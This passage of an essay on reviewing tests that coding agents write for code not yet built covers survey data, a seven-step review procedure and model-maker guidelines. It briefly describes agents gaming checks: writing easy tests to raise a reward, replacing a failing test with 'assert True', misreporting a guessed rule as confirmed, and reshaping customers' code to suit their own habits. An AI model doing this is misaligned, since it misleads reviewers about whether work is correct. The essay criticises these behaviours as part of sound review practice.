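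Nobody at the company asked for an agent that changes customers' code to suit itself. Choosing between versions this way has the same effect as population-based training, though the selection pressure would be much weaker than in the experiments because there are only two versions and one choice. Moving the versions between shops every week would reduce B's advantage, because A would also work on code that B had changed.

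The example assumes that an agent works better in code that fits its habits, and the evidence for this is mixed. When Chen, Yang and colleagues put unfamiliar names into well-known projects, models solved fewer tasks, but the changes made no difference to how many newer tasks the models solved.

The same incentive can arise on a smaller scale within a single task. If training rewarded an agent for passing tests it wrote itself, the agent could raise its score by writing easy tests, such as the refund test, which code can pass by returning a fixed answer.

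None of the studies described here shows a current coding agent changing projects or users to get better results later. Krueger and colleagues studied very small learners in artificial settings. Models' bias towards their makers' own services may look like an example of this behaviour, but a model could acquire that bias from reading a lot of its maker's documentation, without any reward for winning customers.

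A convincing test would look for a sacrifice, as the two simple tests do. Researchers could train copies of one agent on long series of tasks, keeping some on the same project and moving others to a new project after each task. If only the agents that stayed began to accept lower scores early on to introduce their own conventions, the incentive would be the most likely explanation. A preference that appeared equally in both groups would need a different explanation.

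### People have always set conventions

A sceptic could reply that programmers have always copied experts, textbooks and popular libraries. Agents may simply be replacing one set of unexamined habits with another. Gu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Meyerovich and Rabkin, who found that existing code, available libraries and community size often affect a programming language's adoption more than its technical merits do. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) describes earlier surveys in which developers generally had no clear reason for choosing a library and took whatever met their immediate need.

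This reply is right that few developers carefully weigh every option, so agents should not be compared with developers who do. A convention can also be useful mainly because it is shared. Once nearly all projects use `refunds`, programmers who have never met will usually pick the same name, and they will find their way around unfamiliar code more easily.

People usually pick up coding habits from colleagues and from projects they know, so separate groups can keep separate habits. But a few widely used models can suggest the same conventions to people who have no contact with one another. Local differences have persisted so far. In five of the six languages that Tamura and Tsugawa studied, projects still had more similar naming styles if their owners were close to each other in the network of people who had worked on the same code, even as naming styles became more alike overall.

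Agents' habits can also change much faster than people's. A new model can have different preferences from its predecessor in several categories at once, and everyone who switches to it gets those preferences immediately. This makes a bad convention easier to correct, but it also gives unusual influence to the company that trains the model and to anyone else who can affect its choices. Software vendors have noticed this. According to Amplifying, the hosting company Vercel publishes more than 40 rules for React code that developers can install with one command and that agents from several companies then follow.

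Experts and library authors have commercial interests too, but their advice is usually easier to recognise as advice. A developer who reads a cloud company's tutorial knows who wrote it and expects it to recommend that company's services. When an agent chooses the same services in one of many files it writes, the developer may not notice the choice.

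## How people should review a specification an agent wrote

Colleagues can notice an agent's choices when they review its pull request, but they usually check only that the code works and the tests pass. Suppose an agent writes the refund test, a developer writes a function to satisfy it, and a colleague then reviews both. The passing test shows only that the function matches the test. The colleague may take it to mean that refunds are supposed to start as pending, although nobody at the shop has decided that.

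The choice was easier to see on Monday, when the test failed and anyone who ran it had to ask why. Once the function exists, the test looks like any other test in the project. A developer may later learn that the bank pays refunds immediately and change the status to "completed". The old test will then fail, and the developer may conclude that the change is wrong.

Correcting an agent's guess can break other programs that already rely on it. UT Austin's *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, a set of teaching slides, uses the example of a rate limiter, which controls how many requests each client can make. Each client has a balance of up to five tokens, and every request uses some. The description doesn't cover a request that needs more than five. An agent might make the limiter return "try again in five seconds", and the program that sends requests would then schedule a retry that can't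 succeed.

Reviewers may also give tests less attention than other code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people who had reviewed code how likely they were to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation if the project's automatic checks passed. For added tests, 61.5% answered "likely" or "very likely", compared with 7.5% for complex feature logic. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, so these figures don't show what they actually did. Still, a pull request containing only the refund test counts as an added test, even though that test sets business rules that reviewers would examine closely in feature code.

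### How much review agents' changes get

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only by other agents, so 84% had no visible human review. For a fairer comparison, they also looked at projects with pull requests from both agents and people.

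| | By agents, all projects | By agents, shared projects | By people, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only agents reviewed | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviews of agents' work about as often as in reviews of human work, so the 84% doesn't show that developers neglect a change because an agent wrote it. It may have more to do with which projects use agents.

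About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Some of the other comments were as brief as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so even the 30% overstates how often someone discussed the change in detail.

However, a person can read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed. The speed of some merges suggests that any reading was quick or happened elsewhere. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) studied the same collection in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* Nearly all of its pull requests date from January to July 2025, and OpenAI's agent Codex wrote about two-thirds of them. Among Codex's closed pull requests that touched tests, the median change was 133 lines and the median time from opening to closing was under a minute.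 Developers may have read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, which GitHub would not record.

The share of agents' pull requests that added or changed tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Authors or reviewers revised those tests before closing the pull request in anywhere from 4% of Codex's test pull requests to 59% of those by another agent, Devin. Haque and colleagues couldn't tell whether people or agents made the revisions.

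More recent data suggest that agents add tests readily but maintain existing ones less. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that didn't, all from 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, pull requests with agent traces had about 1.5 times the odds of adding tests, 0.70 to 0.76 times the odds of modifying existing tests, and 0.51 to 0.77 times the odds of deleting any. If 20% of a project's human pull requests modified tests, an odds ratio of 0.73 would mean that about 15% of its agent pull requests did.

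Milanese and colleagues suggest that obsolete tests may accumulate where agents contribute most, although they did not follow projects over time. Developers may also have given agents tasks that call for new tests. If obsolete tests do accumulate this way, a wrong requirement such as an unwanted "pending" could last longer in projects that rely on agents, because fewer changes would remove it.

The agents' new tests contained a check more often than the human ones did, and most other features of their structure showed no detectable difference. In pull requests that changed only tests, the agents' tests covered less of the code they ran (44.5% of lines against 55.6%), but only 11 projects had such pull requests from both agents and humans.

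### Seven steps for a test that names something missing

When an agent's test refers to something that doesn't exist, a team can use the following steps, ideally before anyone builds it. Some steps come from published advice or experiments, and others are proposals. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. List every unresolved reference, including test data and settings as well as functions and files. This is a proposal, but it addresses a problem reviewers already report. One of those surveyed by Rahman and colleagues runs AI-written changes locally because they may pass the automatic checks and still use interfaces "that do not exist".
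2. Mark each reference as existing, planned or assumed. "Existing" means that someone can point to the file or documentation, "planned" that a person has agreed to build it, and "assumed" that neither is true. The labels are a proposal. They build on a distinction by ezyang, in *Respect the Spec*, between the parts of a system that a programmer may change and the parts that a programmer has to accept. The shop can wish for a `billing.refunds` module and then write it, but it can't wish for a new feature in the bank's interface.
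3. Name a person who owns the contract. In the survey, 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain an AI-written change before they reviewed it.
4. Have that person approve the choices that callers will see. UT Austin recommends asking the agent to list normal, borderline and invalid inputs with the possible results for each, and telling it, "Do not choose product policy." The agent finds the open questions and a person answers them.
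5. Confirm that the test fails for the right reason. Some of the surveyed reviewers ask for tests that fail before a change and pass after it. If the whole module is missing, a developer should first add an empty function to get past the import error.
6. Run the test against faulty versions. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, used an agent to write versions with deliberate faults and counted how many the tests caught. A developer can do this before the real function exists by writing a few bad ones by hand.
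7. Remove demands that nobody adopts. Rehan tells the agent that writes tests to leave out any expectation it can't trace to a clause of the specification. Applying the same rule during review, and deleting the tests that fail it, is a proposal.

Milanese and colleagues recommend a quick check that a modified existing test still contains an assertion. That would miss a case ezyang describes, in which the model Sonnet couldn't fix a failing test and replaced its contents with `assert True`. The reviewer therefore also has to read what the assertion checks.

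### The refund test after review

At the shop, the developer in charge of payments agrees to own the refund contract. She goes through the agent's test and marks what it relies on.

| Item in the test | Mark | What she decides |
|---|---|---|
| `billing` package | Existing | No change |
| `billing.refunds` and `issue_partial_refund` | Assumed | After a search finds no refund code, the shop will build both |
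| Order `ORD-1042` | Assumed | The test must create the order itself |
| `1500` | Assumed | Amounts are in whole cents |
| "status" with the value "pending" | Assumed | The bank confirms that refunds take two days, so it stays |

The test refers to an order but never creates one, so it could fail even with a correct function. The import error had hidden this problem.

She also asks the agent for borderline inputs, and it lists refunds of zero and of less than zero. The refund function shown earlier, which served as the correct version for counting mutants, accepts both. If someone asks for a refund of −500 cents on an order with 4000 left to refund, −500 is not more than 4000, so the function goes ahead. It subtracts −500, which raises the balance to 4500, and returns "pending". She decides that the function should reject such amounts, and the agent rewrites the test as two (leaving out the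 import lines, and using a `create_order` helper that the shop already has):

```python
def test_partial_refund_lowers_balance():
    create_order("ORD-1042", refundable=4000)
    result = issue_partial_refund("ORD-1042", cents=1500)
    assert result["status"] == "pending"
    assert find_order("ORD-1042")["refundable"] == 2500

def test_refund_must_be_positive():
    create_order("ORD-1042", refundable=4000)
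    for cents in (0, -500):
        with pytest.raises(ValueError):
            issue_partial_refund("ORD-1042", cents=cents)
```

A function that only returns "pending" passed the original test but fails both new ones. The new tests still miss the mutant that rejects a refund of the whole balance, so she keeps the earlier test that refunds all 4000 cents. The agent had also written a test that requires a confirmation email for every refund. Nobody asked for these emails and she doesn't want them, so she deletes that test.

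### Who writes the tests and who writes the code

A team can have one agent write both tests and code, give the two jobs to separate agents, or have a person approve the tests before coding starts.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes both in one session | Quick, and the names match | The tests and code can share one misunderstanding |
| Separate agents | The test author can't copy mistakes from the code | Both agents can make the same assumption |
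| A person approves the tests first | Somebody has chosen the behaviour | The person may skim the tests or overlook a missing case |

Separate sessions help even if both use the same model, since models caught more faults when they wrote tests without seeing faulty code. Rehan separates the jobs more strictly. (The method shares its acronym with *TDAD*, an unrelated study of how often agents break working code.) Its product is a prompt, the written instructions for an agent that might, for example, answer customers' requests. A person writes a specification with the rules the agent must follow, and then:

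- One coding agent turns the specification into tests and sets aside 30 to 60% of them as hidden tests.
- Another coding agent edits the prompt until it passes the visible tests. It can't open the hidden tests or change the visible ones.
- The hidden tests then run on the finished prompt.
- A third coding agent, which sees no tests, writes faulty versions of the prompt, such as one that skips the identity check. The visible tests run on each of these.

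Rehan tried this on four specifications, three times each, and then changed the requirements and repeated the process.

| | Original requirements | Changed requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed every visible test | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Hidden tests passed in those runs | 97.3% | 77.7% |
| Faulty versions caught in those runs | 95.9% | 100% |

With the changed requirements, prompts that passed every visible test still failed more than a fifth of the hidden tests on average, and one passed only 51.1% of them. A team that checked only the visible tests would have thought these prompts were finished. The process usually took 30 to 60 minutes and cost two to three dollars per version of a specification.

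Vague specifications caused some of the failures. If a specification requires the agent to ask about "ambiguous" requests but gives no examples, one test may require it to ask what "top customers" means while another requires an immediate answer, and no prompt can pass both. Conflicting tests caused two of the five failed runs with changed requirements, and a person might have resolved the conflicts by clarifying the specification.

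The experiment was small and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every job. Rehan didn't try leaving out the hidden tests or the faulty versions, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Hidden tests come from the same specification as the visible ones, so if the shop's specification wrongly has refunds start as pending, the hidden tests will require that too.

Using several agents doesn't solve this either. Researchers at UT Austin had six agents, on four different models, build the rate limiter from the same vague description. All six allowed a request for zero tokens, although the intended rule was to reject it. Five allowed a request for −1 tokens, and in four of those cases the client's balance rose above its limit, the same kind of fault as a negative refund. A second agent testing any of these limiters might well have made the same assumption and found nothing wrong.

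For the refund function, it is probably best to have a person approve the tests, have an agent that can't edit them write the code, and use a few hidden tests to check cases such as a refund of exactly the full balance. For a small internal function, one agent and an ordinary review may be enough.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

If agents reported their assumptions, reviewers would have less to search for. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents cover assumptions and the limits of a task.

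The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec lists controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. A 2025 edition had the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes an agent as "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

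*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But it also counts it as a fault to ask more questions than necessary during simple agentic tasks. An agent that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

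Both companies' rules fit the refund case fairly well, although the parts quoted here don't mention tests for missing code. An agent can choose a conventional name like `billing.refunds` without asking. It should at least mention that it assumed refunds start as pending, because that changes what customers experience. If the request was only to fix a bug in `cancel_item`, a new refund interface would probably go beyond the task, and the agent should suggest it instead of writing tests that require it.

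Askell and Carlsmith also say that an agent that can't find a good general solution to make tests pass should tell the user so, and not write code that handles only the tested cases. A function that always returns "pending" and moves no money is such code, unless the developer knows it's temporary.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they don't show how reliably the models do so. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may fall short of the constitution. An agent may also fail to report an assumption because it never treated the matter as a choice, as probably happened with the rate limiter's zero-cost requests. A project can therefore add its own instructions, such as requiring every pull request to list any names, values and business rules the agent assumed.

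### Whether the review is worth the time

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. One complained about changes that save the author ten minutes but take an hour to review. Seven extra steps for every test would add to this workload, and tired reviewers might approve everything.

The full review procedure is probably best kept for behaviour that customers or other teams will rely on, because mistakes there can take much longer to correct later. Suppose, to use invented figures, that approving the refund test's choices takes ten minutes, and that correcting a wrong status after other code depends on it takes 16 hours. The review then saves time if it prevents such a mistake more than once in every 96 tests (960 minutes divided by 10). If the test only specified the name of a private helper function,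 which takes ten minutes to change later, the review would have to find a mistake every time to save as much time as it took.

UT Austin reduces reviewers' work by having them look at open choices, failed checks and contradictions instead of every changed line. In its example, the agent reports that three approved rules have passing tests and that one file, `batcher.py`, conflicts with them, so the reviewer has one question to settle. This saves a lot of time if the agent's report is complete, but the reviewer still needs to read the code where a mistake would be serious.

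Agents' guesses are often good, which is a fair reason to accept most names quickly but a weaker reason to accept behaviour. The agents that built the rate limiter handled zero-cost requests the same way because they shared a convention, but the designers wanted something different.

People write arbitrary tests too, such as the pyreverse tests that required the name `get_annotation`, so a test doesn't deserve trust just because a person wrote it. A team could reasonably use the same review steps for human-written tests that refer to code that doesn't exist yet, and 19.2% of the surveyed reviewers already apply the same entry criteria whoever the author is.

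A colleague who wrote a test can usually explain it, but many respondents said they had to work out the purpose of AI-written changes themselves, because the explanation was missing or showed little knowledge of the project. People also forget and change jobs, so a short note about who approved a choice and why is useful whether a person or an agent wrote the test.

### Who answers for the contract

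Suppose the shop skips all of this. The agent's test requires "pending", a developer writes the function to match, a colleague merges it, and customers wait for refunds that the bank has already paid. The project's history lists the agent as author of the test and the developer as author of the function, so each person involved can say that somebody else made the decision.

Reviewers generally want a person to take responsibility for AI-written work. Of the survey's 195 substantive answers about how communication had changed, 28.7% raised human ownership, for example by asking submitters to confirm that they understood the code and would maintain it. Rahman and colleagues also cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement. Some projects make submitters responsible for understanding, checking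 and maintaining AI-written work.

Such policies work well when one person submits both the test and the code. They are less clear when an agent proposes a specification and somebody else builds it. A reasonable proposal is to make the person who approves a test responsible for the behaviour it requires, and the person who writes the code responsible for meeting that requirement and raising any doubts. If nobody approved the test separately, whoever merges it is responsible for it. This division covers responsibility within a team, not legal liability to customers.

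Under this division, the developer who built the refund function can't defend the status just by pointing to the test. She had reason to ask who wanted that status, as Anscombe's shopper would if he found a list in the street. But the colleague who merged an unapproved test bears most of the responsibility, along with the shop's managers if they expected fast merges and gave nobody the job of checking.

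An agent can't take over this role. It can't refund a customer from its own money or be on call when the payment system fails, and a later session may have no record of why an earlier one chose "pending". The company that makes the agent has some responsibility for its behavior, such as when it reports that it confirmed a rule but only guessed. The shop still has to decide how its own refunds should work.

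The owner's name is most useful where a later developer will see it. The shop could record in a comment above the test who approved the "pending" status, when, and that the reason was the bank's two-day delay. If the bank starts paying at once, the developer who changes the status will know that the test is out of date and whom to ask before changing it.
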